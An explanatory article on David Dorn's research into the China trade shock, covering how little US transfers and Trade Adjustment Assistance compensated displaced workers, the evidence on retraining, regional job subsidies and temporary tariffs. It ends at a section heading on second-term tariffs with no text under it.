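# David Dorn on compensating workers hurt by trade, automation and AI

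## Why Dorn thinks the losers from trade needed help

David Dorn is a labor economist at the University of Zurich, where he is UBS Foundation Professor of Globalization and Labor Markets and directs a research program on equality of opportunity. He studies how trade and new technology change jobs, wages and the regions that depend on them. His best-known work, with David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Gordon Hanson of Harvard, is on the China shock, the surge in Chinese manufacturing exports from the early 1990s to about 2010, and its effects on competing industries and regions. He and Peter Levell of the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London have compared those effects in the United States and Europe.

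Dorn does not argue against trade as such in any of this work. His lecture slides *Trade and Inequality in Europe and the United States*, which are undated but draw on work from 2021, start from David Ricardo's argument that free trade raises total output in every country by letting each specialize in what it produces best. Dorn then asks why free trade still has a downside, and his answer centers on what happens to the workers whose jobs disappear.

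### The textbook case for free trade

A rise in total output does not make everyone better off. Cheap imported furniture helps everyone who buys furniture but hurts domestic furniture workers. Economists' standard reply is the compensation principle: if the winners gain more than the losers lose, the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. If trade saves shoppers $120 million and costs factory workers $100 million, a $100 million transfer would fully compensate the workers and leave the shoppers $20 million better off.

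Dorn and Levell (2024), in *Trade and inequality in Europe and the US*, stress that trade benefits everyone only if the winners actually hand over part of their gains to the losers. In practice this happens mainly through general taxes and benefits, which move income from people with jobs and high earnings to people without them. They note that redistributing enough to compensate the losers fully in this way can make the economy less efficient.

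Compensation also looked less urgent because in the Heckscher–Ohlin model, long the standard account of trade and wages, workers move between industries at no cost. A furniture worker who loses her job soon finds another, and the loss is spread thinly over everyone in the country with similar schooling. As Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) explain in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, this implies that when the furniture factories of North Hickory, North Carolina, close, their former workers suffer little more than equally skilled service workers in Houston or Miami.

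Dani Rodrik points out in *A primer on trade and inequality* that in standard trade theory, at least one group's wages fall by more than the price of the good that became cheapest, so that group is worse off even after finding new work. But early attempts to measure the damage in rich countries found little. In 1995 the economist Paul Krugman and his co-authors called the effect of developing countries' exports on rich countries' labor markets "small, or at least elusive".

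Dorn objects that workers did not move as the model supposed. In Simon Schmid's interview *Mr. President, renounce the tariffs you have announced* (2025), first published in German on December 2, 2024, he said that research had since shown this mobility to be "quite limited", because a new occupation or region means large changes in a person's career and private life. According to the review by Dorn and Levell, Danish workers who change sector bear a one-time cost of 10 to 19% of a year's earnings, by one estimate, and after a lasting 10% fall in manufacturing prices it would take nearly a decade for 90% of the resulting moves to happen. In the United States, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Song found that from 1992 to 2007, manufacturing workers in heavily exposed industries (the 75th percentile) earned 2.9% less per year than those in lightly exposed ones (the 25th percentile). The heavily exposed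 workers changed firms and industries more often but were no more likely to leave their region, which is the reason to study the effects on regions as well as on individual workers.

### Comparing exposed and less exposed regions

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015. Growth was fastest after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and China's position in the American market leveled off around 2010. If the harm came from a slow adjustment, it should have faded after that. To test this, Autor and colleagues followed local outcomes up to 2019, the last year before the pandemic.

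Their units are the 722 commuting zones of the continental United States, each a group of counties that forms one local labor market. For every zone they calculated trade exposure, meaning how much import competition grew in the industries that employed its workers:

*Exposure of a zone = 100 × the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of the zone's jobs) × (growth of US imports from China in that industry ÷ the initial size of the US market for its goods)*

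A zone full of furniture and textile plants has a higher exposure score than a zone with the same number of factory jobs in industries that China did not enter. The average zone's exposure rose by 0.89 percentage points per decade between 2000 and 2012.

Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product. To isolate the part of the growth that came from China's side, the three economists used China's exports to eight other rich countries, industry by industry. They then estimated, for each end year, how employment, population and income changed in more exposed zones relative to less exposed ones. They held constant the zones' initial share of manufacturing, their education and age structure, and their reliance on routine work that machines can take over.

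Marianne Bertrand, in *Comments and Discussion* (2021), published alongside the paper, doubted that the last of these controls was enough, because the low-skill industries that competed with Chinese imports may also have been the ones that adopted labor-saving technology. Autor and colleagues point out that exposure to automation and exposure to imports are barely correlated across commuting zones, and that technological change did not visibly speed up after 2001. This makes it less likely that the effects of automation were mistaken for those of imports, but does not rule it out within particular industries.

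### Jobs that other employers did not replace

By 2019, the average zone's exposure implied a fall in manufacturing employment of 1.54 percentage points of the working-age population, or 55% of the actual fall. Of this loss, 86% became lower overall employment, so extra work elsewhere in the local economy offset only about 14 of every 100 lost factory jobs. These figures combine two data sources. Government job counts imply a loss of 1.59 points, of which 97% became lower employment, while household surveys imply 1.49 points and 74%. The estimate of factory losses is therefore fairly firm, but the share that other employers made up is less certain.

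Estimates of how much the China shock contributed to the national decline in manufacturing are also open to revision. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, attribute about one-quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs to it.

Few people moved away. Autor and colleagues (2021) found no statistically clear fall in the overall working-age population of exposed zones. Only foreign-born residents and native-born adults aged 25 to 39 left in noticeable numbers. The estimates imply that, over 19 years, the 25-to-39 age group grew about 4 percentage points less in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Ordinary differences in growth between zones were around 21 points.

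The effects differed sharply with local education levels. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the 5% most exposed zones. In 2000, 43% of North Hickory's working-age population had a manufacturing job and under 16% had a bachelor's degree. In Raleigh-Cary the figures were 17% and 34%. Across zones with few graduates, each point of exposure lowered manufacturing employment by 1.74 points and total employment by 2.47 points, which means that shops, builders and other local employers cut jobs too. In zones with many graduates, the overall employment rate eventually rose, largely because people left.

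### The dispute over the size of the losses

In *The China Shock Revisited*, Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) also found large job losses in manufacturing, but they reached a different total because new service jobs, on average, made up for those losses. They made the same kind of comparison between commuting zones, for 1997 to 2007, using confidential census records on private workplaces across the country. About 40% of the manufacturing loss came from workplaces that stayed open but changed their main activity from making goods to research, management or wholesale trade. These workplaces often shrank, and their remaining jobs were then counted as services.

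Bloom and colleagues trace the disagreement to three choices: which industry classification to use, whether to divide imports by market size or by the number of workers, and whether to start in 2000. They do not claim that any of these choices is simply right or wrong. The choice of divisor cannot explain the gap with the 2021 results, because Autor, Dorn and Hanson had also switched to market size by then.

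Autor and colleagues replied in 2021 to a 2019 draft of the criticism, before its final version came out. They wrote that they had not found the draft's larger gains in non-manufacturing jobs. Their own estimate was close to zero, but its margin of error was too wide to rule out a substantial offset. They did confirm the draft's finding that job losses lasted in less-educated zones, while better-educated zones eventually gained more jobs than they had lost.

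The two sides now agree on more. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) cite the work of Bloom and his co-authors as related to their own finding that exposed places more than regained the lost jobs after 2010, relative to their initial population, although the exposed workers on average did not. Bloom and colleagues accept that some workers and regions lost from the shock, and they found that service jobs barely offset the losses in less-educated manufacturing areas of the Midwest and South. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that exposed regions everywhere lost jobs on balance. It weakens the argument for helping individuals much less, because new research jobs in a region do little for a machine operator who cannot get one.

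### Which regions lost outright

All of these estimates are relative, showing how much worse an exposed zone did than a less exposed one. A benefit that reached every zone equally, such as cheaper goods, does not show up in the comparison, so a zone that fell behind the average may still have gained. Autor and colleagues (2021) needed an outside estimate of the national gain to find out which zones lost in absolute terms.

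They began with income per person, counting wages, profits, investment income and public benefits. Each point of exposure lowered its growth from 2000 to 2019 by about 2.66 percentage points. A zone at the 75th percentile has an exposure of 1.17 points, which is 0.28 above the national average of 0.89, so its income ends up about 0.74% behind the average (2.66 × 0.28). If trade with China raised average real income by 0.22%, the zone is still about 0.5% worse off than it would be without that trade, but if the average gain was 1.25%, it is about 0.5% better off.

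Both gains come from other economists' research. The 0.22% is the upper end of what two leading trade models imply for the country as a whole. The 1.25% rests on an estimate by Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager that consumer prices fall by 1.4% for each point of import growth (1.4 × 0.89). The same calculation for every zone gives these totals:

| Assumed national gain | Zones that lose on net | Share of US population |
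|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44% (double the model gain) | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25% (price estimate) | 82 | 6.3% |

The number of losing zones therefore depends heavily on a figure that comparing zones cannot provide. Dorn and Levell found that British prices responded only about half as strongly as Jaravel and Sager found American prices did. A response of that size in the United States would mean a gain of roughly 0.6% and between 82 and 173 losing zones. The last row of the table also relies on the assumption that trade with China left average money income unchanged, because it counts only lower prices. The income estimate for 2019 falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, though the estimates for 2014 to 2018 are larger and meet it.

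Under all three assumptions, a minority of places lost outright. Even under the most generous one, about one American in sixteen lives in such a place. These losses are compatible with a national gain. Hanson told Brookings for its summary *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021) that nothing in the paper disputes that free trade raises gross domestic product.

### Concentrated losses, dispersed gains

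In his lecture slides, Dorn describes the effects of trade as "Concentrated Losses, Dispersed Gains." He notes that, by most calculations, consumers gained more from lower prices than workers lost in income. But the losses fell on workers in a few industries and on the regions where those industries cluster, while the gains were similar across regions and skill levels.

Dorn and Levell estimate that the lower prices brought by Chinese competition were worth £375 to £402 per British family between 1999 and 2007. The same competition eliminated 194,000 to 352,000 jobs in the affected industries, not counting their suppliers. The total benefit to consumers was between £19,400 and £32,900 per lost job. Rich and poor households shared this benefit about equally, so lower prices did not even out the damage in the labor market.

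Dorn thinks the gains from trade were large enough to share, but workers did not find equivalent jobs quickly, and in the United States public benefits replaced only a small part of what they lost. He concludes in his slides that economists and politicians were "too sanguine" about free trade and "woefully unprepared" for its effects. Krugman had also changed his mind by then. Dorn quotes him admitting in 2021 that economists, himself included, had tended to underplay the disruption that rapid change causes.

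When Schmid asked in December 2024 whether the people affected had received enough support, Dorn answered "No". He said that the United States lacks Europe's strong safety net, and that an American who loses a job can also lose their home or access to good health care.

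## Income support, Trade Adjustment Assistance and retraining

In his lecture slides, Dorn estimates that government payments and benefits to individuals offset only about 15% of trade-related income losses in the United States. In a November 2023 interview with the Swiss weekly NZZ Magazin, he cited "our analysis" and said that people affected by industrial decline had received on average only $15 in transfers for every $100 of lost earnings (Steck, 2023).

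### Where the 15% comes from

Dorn did not set out the calculation in either place. The closest published estimates go back to Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *The China Syndrome* (2013), and Dorn and Levell restate them in dollars. They compare a local labor market at the 75th percentile of trade exposure with one at the 25th, over the years 2000 to 2007:

| Yearly income or benefit | Change in the more exposed place, relative to the less exposed one |
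|---|---|
| Wages and salaries, per working-age adult | −$581 |
| Social Security and welfare income that households reported, per working-age adult | +$18 |
| All government transfers in official records, per resident | +$63 |

The $18 covers only about 3% of the lost wages, even though these benefits rose by 2.2% more in the exposed place and wages fell by 2.3% more. This is because benefits were much smaller to begin with. The dollar and percentage changes imply that the average adult started with about $800 in benefits and about $25,000 in wages.

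The $63 also includes unemployment pay, medical benefits and educational assistance. Dividing it by $581 gives 11%, but the two amounts aren't directly comparable because the $63 is averaged over all residents, including children and pensioners. If about two-thirds of residents are of working age, $63 per resident is roughly $95 per working-age adult, or 16% of the lost wages. This is close to Dorn's figure, which he probably calculated in a similar way.

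The 15% is an average for a whole region, so it does not show what a typical laid-off worker received. Some got a disability pension worth far more than 15% of their old wage, and others got nothing. About a third of the $63 was medical benefits, which do not cover rent or a mortgage. Dorn and Levell also cite research showing that households in exposed places took on more home-equity and credit-card debt.

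Dorn and Levell, in *Labour market impacts of the China shock* (2024), conclude that the United States "largely failed to compensate losers from globalisation via transfers". They also cite two studies of Denmark. In the first, workers at firms that lost protection from textile and clothing imports earned 3.7% less per year, but their total personal income, which includes transfers and self-employment income, fell by only about 1%. In the second, a doubling of a firm's offshoring cut low-skilled workers' earnings by 1.5% in the following year, and the loss was still 1.3% after counting unemployment benefits and social assistance. Denmark therefore did better than the United States in one case and about the same in the other, so it is a less clear model than its reputation suggests.

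### Benefits for people who had stopped working

Transfers were still higher in exposed places in 2019. The 2021 estimates by Autor and colleagues imply that from 2000 to 2019, transfers per person grew 2.66 percentage points more in a commuting zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th (4.03 × 0.66). The discussion version of their paper gives 1.81 points, apparently by mistake. Its calculation uses 2.75, which measures the estimate's statistical precision, instead of the estimate itself, 4.03.

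Most of the increase came from Social Security, which pays retirement and disability pensions, and Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled people. Autor and colleagues explain that people get these benefits after they leave the labor force, either by retiring or because a medical assessment has found them unable to hold a job. Means-tested programs, which are reserved for people with low incomes, hardly grew, even though incomes in these places had fallen.

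Most of the extra money therefore went to people who had given up paid work, and little of it supported people between jobs. Autor and colleagues think this may help explain why employment in exposed places stayed low for so long. The estimates cannot show how much the benefits themselves drew people out of work. A 58-year-old machinist who claims a disability pension may have preferred it to a new job, or may have been unable to find one.

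This kind of support also reduces economic efficiency. In an early draft of *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that the medium-run loss from greater use of public benefits was of the same order of magnitude as American consumers' gains from trade with China.

### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

The United States did have a program designed for these workers. President Kennedy's administration set up Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962, on the argument that if the nation chose not to raise tariffs, the federal government should bear part of the cost to those whom imports hurt. Dorn and Levell describe how a worker got help from it:

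1. **Petition.** A group of at least three workers applied to the US Department of Labor. Their union, their former employer or a state career center could also apply for them.
2. **Certification.** An investigator decided whether the workers' firm had laid them off because trade had reduced its sales or production. Imports and outsourcing both counted, including when they had hit the firm's suppliers or customers. The department approved 63% of petitions.
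3. **Training.** The program mainly paid for retraining, usually for a specific occupation such as office clerk, computer operator, medical assistant or nursing aide.
4. **Income support.** Workers could draw unemployment benefits for up to three years while they trained. The usual limit in most states was 26 weeks.
5. **Other help.** TAA paid a relocation allowance to workers who found a long-term job outside their commuting area, and a wage subsidy to workers over 50 who accepted a lower-paid job.

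Between 2015 and 2019 the department accepted about 830 petitions a year, which gave nearly 90,000 workers a year access to benefits. TAA spending was well targeted, growing fastest where Chinese competition grew fastest. But it accounted for less than 1% of the growth in transfers that import competition caused, or less than 63 cents of the extra $63 per resident.

Autor and colleagues wrote in 2021 that TAA was "far too small" to reach most workers who lost their jobs to imports in the 1990s and 2000s. In a summary of the paper published by Brookings, they call its effect on income per person in exposed areas "vanishingly small". They also object that the program helps only people who lost their jobs to trade. The European Union's equivalent, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, is smaller still because it usually requires at least 500 layoffs at a single firm. It supported about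 4,000 workers a year between 2015 and 2020.

TAA stopped admitting new workers on July 1, 2022, because Congress had not renewed its authorization. From that date, the Department of Labor could not accept new petitions or decide pending ones. Workers certified earlier could keep their benefits. Congress had still not revived the program by the summer of 2025. *In the News*, Dorn's list of press articles that refer to his research, includes a New York Times piece of August 25, 2025, headlined "Workers Who Lost Jobs to Trade Needed Help. Washington Cut the Funding."

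### What retraining achieved

TAA is a form of active labor market policy, which means public help in finding work. In his slides, Dorn lists job counseling, retraining, and wage and moving subsidies under this heading, and describes them all as "sometimes effective, but expensive".

The best evidence on TAA itself comes from a 2018 study by the economist Benjamin Hyman, which Dorn and Levell describe in detail. Approved applicants had usually suffered larger trade shocks than rejected ones, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Hyman instead used the fact that some investigators were more lenient than others. In close cases, approval depended partly on who happened to handle the petition, so the approved and rejected workers were otherwise similar.

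Using petitions from 24 states between 1974 and 2016, he found that approved workers earned about $10,000 less over the first two years, because training delayed their return to work. Over the next eight years they earned about $60,000 more, partly because they were more likely to have a job. The net gain of about $50,000 over ten years is large for people who had earned about $23,000 a year before the layoff. This estimate applies only to workers whose petitions were close calls. Workers with an overwhelming case for help, such as those from a town's only large factory, may have gained more or less.

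Whether the program was worth its cost to the country is less clear. Hyman compared the workers' gains with the program's costs, including the damage that taxes do to the economy and the fact that longer benefits tend to keep people out of work. TAA earned a return of 9% if raising a dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, and zero if it costs an extra 75 cents. Both parts of Dorn's verdict fit these results, but whether TAA was "expensive" depends on how much taxes cost the economy, which economists have not settled.

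Dorn and Levell cite a 2021 evaluation by Hyman and co-authors, which found little sign that TAA's wage subsidy for workers over 50 improved their prospects. But a later study by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), showed that workers eligible for the subsidy found jobs sooner and earned more in total over the long run. Dorn and Levell report that TAA also offered moving subsidies, but cite no estimate of their effects.

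There is broader evidence on programs open to all unemployed people. Dorn and Levell cite a review of several hundred evaluations, most of them European. In about two-thirds, the program clearly raised participants' chances of having a job two or three years after it ended, and programs that built skills did best. Most evaluations did not report program costs, so the review is much stronger evidence that these programs sometimes work than that they are expensive.

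Dorn and Levell also asked whether countries that spend more on this kind of help suffered less from Chinese competition. Among the countries they compared, the United States and the United Kingdom spent the least and had some of the largest local job losses for a given rise in imports. Norway spent the most per unemployed worker and had the smallest losses. They call this tentative evidence that such spending helps, and it can hardly be more than that, because the comparison covers so few countries and Norway differs from the United States in many other ways.

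Autor has separately made a similar comparison. In a Q&A with MIT News published shortly before the 2021 paper, he said that Denmark spends about 3% of its gross domestic product on active labor market policy, while the United States spends about 0.3%. Danish employers can dismiss most workers easily, he said, but the state is heavily involved in retraining them and getting them back to work. He argued that the United States should have much better adjustment assistance.

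Dorn's joint work with Levell is more favorable to retraining than his slides are. In the 2021 summary of their research, they suggest supporting displaced workers with a combination of skills training, transfers to prevent hardship, and policies that create jobs in depressed places. In 2024 they wrote that retraining holds "some promise", though results vary widely between programs. They see an advantage over cash because a new job both replaces lost income and protects people from the social harm of long-term joblessness, such as the poor health and family breakdown found in exposed regions. Supporting workers may also have a political benefit. In a survey study they cite, people in Europe and North America were less likely to favor protectionism if their country had more generous unemployment benefits and job programs.

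### What Dorn himself has called for

Speaking on his own, Dorn has supported a stronger safety net in general terms. In *Preventing Social Decline*, an interview first published in the University of Zurich's magazine in December 2022, Nickl asked him how to prevent social decline among workers. Part of his answer was to ease the financial difficulties of people who had lost their jobs and to support their search for work with further education and advice. He said such services are significantly better developed in Europe than in the United States.

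In the same interview he called taxes and state benefits the most important means of redistribution. He said that many economists favor taxing very large inheritances, and that such a tax would be less painful than others and would not greatly affect the economy. He did not say whether high earners should pay more.

He was more direct with Steck in November 2023, saying that a well-developed safety net cushions the consequences of job loss and that American measures had been insufficient. He thought policymakers would achieve more by dealing with the harmful effects of change, for example through better social protection for Americans who have lost their jobs, than by cutting trade ties.

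In December 2024 Schmid asked Dorn whether he would advise Donald Trump to do something for the welfare state. Dorn replied that the welfare state is controversial in the United States and that people would rather work than depend on the government. But he said that, from a researcher's point of view, more investment in child welfare would clearly help, because supporting poor families improves children's health and education and helps them do better in the labor market later.

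This proposal would do little to replace a laid-off parent's wage, but it addresses the harm to children. Dorn and Levell report that children in exposed American regions became more likely to grow up in poor, single-parent households. Dorn did not say in any of these interviews how large a benefit should be, how long it should last or who should qualify.

### Was the neglect an oversight?

Dorn describes the lack of help mainly as a failure of foresight. *Tired of economists’ misdirection on globalization*, an undated post from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, rejects this kind of account. "Ignoring the losers was deliberate", it argues. Its main evidence is that in 1981 the Reagan administration cut TAA's weekly payments from 70% of a worker's former wage to 50%, and that neither party later tried to restore them. It adds that a dozen states were weakening unemployment insurance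 at the time of writing, when only about one unemployed person in four received it.

The history of TAA gives this objection some force. Kennedy had promised help to workers hurt by imports almost 40 years before China joined the World Trade Organization, so politicians knew that trade would have losers. They chose to cut the program in 1981 and to let it lapse in 2022. Ignorance cannot explain the 2022 decision, because *The China Syndrome* had documented the damage nine years earlier. It is a better explanation for the 1990s, when leading economists still thought the harm was small. Politicians could have cut help on purpose while economists honestly underestimated how many people would need it.

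The institute's second objection is that retraining displaced factory workers would leave most of the harm unaddressed. It argues that trade with low-wage countries permanently lowers the pay of all workers without a college degree, who make up two-thirds or more of the workforce. It calls instead for full employment, stronger collective bargaining, a robust minimum wage and better social insurance.

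Dorn's regional comparisons cannot settle this point, because they cannot detect a fall in wages that was the same everywhere. They do show that workers in exposed places suffered additional losses, and a higher national minimum wage would not help those who no longer have a job.

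## Regional aid and temporary tariffs

Retraining helps only if workers can find a job afterward. In a town where the furniture factory has closed and the shops are cutting staff too, a newly trained office clerk may find nobody hiring. She could move away, but few people in exposed regions did. Place-based policy is meant to bring jobs to distressed regions instead, for example through investment subsidies, tax breaks or infrastructure.

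Economists were long wary of such policies. Edward Glaeser, a Harvard urban economist who discussed the 2021 paper at Brookings alongside Bertrand, explains that his field also used to assume people would move until similar workers were about equally well off everywhere, which left no reason to favor one place over another.

The China shock undermined this assumption. In *Places versus people*, Autor and colleagues name two conditions under which regional aid may benefit the country as a whole: productive firms and workers cluster in rich regions because they gain from being close to each other, and market obstacles keep other people stuck in poor regions. A local shock can then last a long time, because a region losing its main industry attracts fewer new firms. The paper adds that economists have done little work on whether regional aid reduces the harm from trade.

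### How the authors' position changed

Autor, Dorn and Hanson were most favorable to regional aid in September 2021. In the conference draft of *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, they wrote that job growth in regions with chronic joblessness "may be the most comprehensive way to help workers" who face lasting local job losses.

In the October 2021 version, Autor and colleagues say only that such growth "may help", and they do not recommend a particular subsidy or say how much to spend. They support the idea with two pieces of research. Benjamin Austin, Glaeser and Lawrence Summers found in 2016 that changes in employers' demand for labor affect employment more in places where many people were already out of work. Timothy Bartik, an economist who studies regional job policies, argued in 2020 that job growth in distressed regions especially benefits low-wage workers.

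By May 2025 the three economists were more cautious. In their essay on the China shock and American politics, they call place-based policy an "at-first-blush appealing" response but warn that it has "complex targeting effects". They base this warning on their new results in *Places versus people*, a working paper that Autor and colleagues released that February.

### Who got the new jobs

The 2021 paper compared commuting zones and did not follow individual workers. Employment in a zone can recover because laid-off workers find new jobs or because other people take jobs there, and totals for the zone cannot separate the two.

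Autor, Dorn and Hanson worked with Maggie Jones of the US Census Bureau and Bradley Setzler of Pennsylvania State University. They linked the earnings records that states keep for unemployment insurance to census, survey and tax data. This let them follow the same people in 43 states from 2000 to 2019 and see each person's employer, industry, commuting zone and yearly earnings.

Their estimates compare zones that differ by one standard deviation in trade exposure. This is a large difference, but 36% of manufacturing workers faced a shock of at least that size. By 2010 the more exposed zone had lost 0.84 factory jobs for every 100 working-age adults who had lived there in 2000, and growth in other industries had offset about 60% of the loss. By 2013 it had offset all of it. The totals for 2019 look like this:

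| Jobs in 2019 | Change since 2000 per 100 initial working-age adults, relative to a less exposed zone |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −1.38 |
| All other industries | +3.49 |
| **Total** | **+2.11** |
| Women / men | +1.54 / +0.57 |
| With / without a four-year degree | +1.92 / +0.19 |
| Bottom / middle / top third of earnings | +1.31 / +0.68 / +0.12 |

The total has a wide margin of error, from almost nothing to about 4 jobs per 100 adults, but the breakdown by group is clearer. People with a four-year degree account for about nine-tenths of the net gain, and women for almost three-quarters. Many of the new workers were US-born Hispanics who had been too young to work in 2000, or immigrants taking their first American job. The number of white workers barely changed.

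More than half of the added jobs were in health and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. Over 60% of the net gain was among workers in the bottom third of earnings. Earnings are measured annually, so some of the low pay may reflect part-time or part-year work.

The number of jobs recovered, but the share of adults with a job did not. For example, if a town with 10,000 working-age adults and 7,000 jobs gains 500 adults and 210 jobs, its employment rate falls from 70% to under 69%. In the more exposed zones, the rate was still about 1 percentage point lower in 2019, though this estimate is not statistically significant at the usual level.

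This explains much of the apparent conflict with the 2021 paper, which measured jobs against the current population. But the 2021 paper found no clear change in the number of working-age adults, while the 2025 estimates show growth of 3 to 5%. This difference may be partly because the newer estimates hold fewer local characteristics constant.

### What happened to the factory workers

Autor and colleagues also followed workers who had factory jobs in 2000. For every 100 of them still of working age in 2019, the more exposed zone had 2.5 more working locally outside manufacturing, 1.2 fewer in local factory jobs and 1.6 fewer working in another zone. Exposure to imports therefore made these workers less likely to move away, the opposite of what standard models predict.

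Their employment rate had almost caught up with that of similar workers elsewhere by 2019, but their pay had not. Workers who started in the middle third of earnings were more likely to fall into the bottom third and less likely to reach the top third. Much of this lost progress was among people who had kept a factory job in the same zone. Workers who started in the top third had nearly recovered.

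The lasting loss for these workers was therefore more often lower pay than joblessness. A policy that only adds local jobs does little to raise their pay, especially if the new jobs are in restaurants and grocery stores.

### How a regional job subsidy can miss its target

Suppose a state pays employers $10,000 for each of 1,000 new jobs in a region that lost its factories, or $10 million in total. In the 2025 estimates, the growth in jobs outside manufacturing was roughly ten times the extra movement of former factory workers into such jobs. If the subsidized jobs follow the same pattern, about 100 go to former factory workers and 900 to other people, so the state spends about $100,000 for each former factory worker hired. The cost is higher if employers would have created some of the jobs anyway.

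The other 900 people benefit too, and some of them may be the children of laid-off workers. Autor and colleagues write that aid to exposed places may help both new arrivals and the incumbents, who have become less likely to leave. Whether the subsidy succeeds depends on whether it is meant to revive the region or to compensate the people who lost from trade.

The example assumes that a subsidy would create the same kinds of jobs as the recovery did. The growth after 2010 came largely from hospitals, schools and stores, while a subsidized machine shop might hire many more former machinists. The 2025 results show who benefits from that kind of recovery, so they are only indirect evidence about a well-designed subsidy.

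Federal benefits may already act as unintended regional aid. As a possible explanation for further research, Autor and colleagues suggest that when factory workers retire where they are, Social Security and Medicare bring money into the region and pay for health care and other local services. Mobile workers, such as immigrants and recent graduates, then move in to fill the resulting jobs. If this is right, the benefits support retired workers directly, but the jobs they create go mostly to others.

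### Hanson's proposals

Hanson has been more specific than the joint papers. In a 2021 interview that Brookings quotes in its summary of the paper, he said that place-based policy could include:

- higher unemployment insurance payments in labor markets hit by a shock
- a larger earned income tax credit, which tops up the income of low-paid workers, in the same places
- training programs for displaced workers, tailored to the region
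- assistance and consulting for the employers that remain.

These were Hanson's suggestions, and Dorn did not make them in the papers the two wrote together. Unemployment insurance goes to people who have lost a job, so it would miss most of the newcomers and young adults in the example above. The tax credit would go to anyone in the region with a low-paid job, including new arrivals, but not to people who cannot find work.

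### Should people move instead?

Glaeser mainly objects that the right remedy depends on why these regions failed to recover, which economists do not yet know. If Chinese competition kept spreading to new industries, short-term relief might be enough until it stopped. If the regions lacked skills, they need better education and more entrepreneurs. If licensing rules and other regulations stop people from changing occupation or opening a business, governments should remove them.

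Glaeser's last explanation weakens the case for regional aid the most. He points to research showing that poor people largely stopped moving from low-wage to high-wage states after 1980, plausibly because high-wage states make it hard to build cheap housing. If so, it may make more sense to allow more building in productive regions than to bring jobs to struggling ones.

The 2025 results suggest that housing costs only partly explain why workers stay. High rents in Boston or San Francisco discourage factory workers everywhere from moving there, but workers in exposed zones became less likely to move than similar workers in other zones. Bertrand suggests reasons that may apply more strongly in struggling places. Homeowners whose property lost value in the Great Recession may have been unable to sell for enough to repay their mortgage and buy elsewhere. Family and friends may also serve as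 a private safety net, which is hard to leave behind when the public one is weak. If she is right, better unemployment benefits could make it easier for people to leave.

Glaeser is not against all regional aid. In his conference slides, *Comments on Autor, Dorn and Hanson's “On the Persistence of the China Shock”* (2021), he wrote that place-based responses are "more difficult", but that rising joblessness among people of prime working age has made the collapse of a local economy more costly. He listed targeted employment subsidies, with a question mark, as a possible response.

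His 2016 research with Austin and Summers supports such subsidies, because the same increase in demand for workers raises employment more where joblessness is high. The 2025 results raise the possibility that outsiders would take many of the new jobs. Paying employers the subsidy only for hiring local people who have been out of work would reduce that risk, but it would still not help incumbent workers who have jobs at lower pay.

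### Temporary tariffs with an end date

A safeguard tariff is a temporary import duty that world trade rules allow when a surge of imports threatens a domestic industry. It is meant to slow the damage that regional aid addresses afterward.

Dorn told Schmid in December 2024 that Western countries could have relied more on temporary tariffs to soften the disruption from trade. His example was the American shoe industry, which lost 80% of its jobs. He said a temporary tariff can give a threatened industry the time it needs to adapt to international competition.

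Dorn's condition for a safeguard tariff is a clear plan for removing it. Without one, he said, a country risks keeping industries alive that can no longer compete. Consumers and other companies then have to buy domestic products that are often overpriced and out of date, which makes the rest of the economy less competitive. He did not say how high the tariff should be or how long it should last.

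A delay could help workers even in an industry that will eventually shrink. Autor and colleagues found that 56% of the long-run decline in factory jobs they attribute to the China shock came from fewer young people entering manufacturing. If the decline is slower, more of it can happen through retirement and reduced hiring, and less through layoffs. This argument fits Dorn's view that workers need time to adjust, though he did not make it himself.

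The same reasoning does not apply once the jobs have gone. A worker who lost a furniture job in 2003 may have retired or changed occupation by 2018, and a new factory would probably hire someone younger. In October 2021 Autor and colleagues wrote that they knew of no research that would justify using later protection to help workers hurt by past import competition.

Dorn was also cautious about tariffs on Chinese electric cars. When Schmid asked about the high American tariffs introduced under President Biden, which Krugman supports, Dorn said he was "a bit more skeptical". He thought the European Union's tariffs were better justified, because they are lower and their level depends on the subsidies China gives its carmakers. But he still called them dangerous, because many European carmakers do a large share of their business in China and would suffer if China retaliated.

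### What the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 achieved

In the 2024 working paper *Help for the Heartland?*, Dorn, Autor, Hanson and Anne Beck studied the effects of the tariffs from Trump's first term. They compared local areas by how much the new American tariffs protected their industries, how much foreign retaliation hit their exports, and how much their farmers received in federal subsidies as compensation.

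They found that the import tariffs did not change employment in the protected industries. Retaliatory tariffs reduced employment, mainly in agriculture, and the farm subsidies made up for only part of the damage. Dorn gave Schmid a similar summary of the research on these tariffs, saying that consumer prices rose, no additional industrial jobs appeared, and farming sectors such as cotton lost jobs after China responded.

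A paper from early 2024 can cover only the first few years of the tariffs, and a new factory may take longer than that to plan and build. Like the China shock research, the paper also measures only differences between places. The tariffs may therefore have slower effects that the paper does not capture, but they clearly did not bring the quick recovery in factory jobs that the government had promised.

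The tariffs were more successful politically. Autor and colleagues report that people in protected areas became less likely to identify as Democrats and more likely to support Trump in 2020. Dorn gave Schmid two explanations. Trump probably misled some voters by taking credit for new factories that companies had announced years earlier. Other voters knew that tariffs were harmful but accepted this because they thought China was suffering more. In a 2019 poll, 80% of Republicans favored tariffs, though 37% agreed that tariffs hurt the United States more than China, which suggests that some voters supported them despite the harm.

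Dorn was somewhat more positive about Biden's industrial subsidies. He told Schmid that strengthening important domestic industries was a legitimate goal, and that this policy, unlike Trump's tariffs, was at least creating jobs. But he questioned whether a subsidy race was the right method, and whether the government could pick industries that would eventually survive without support.

### Trump's second-term tariffs

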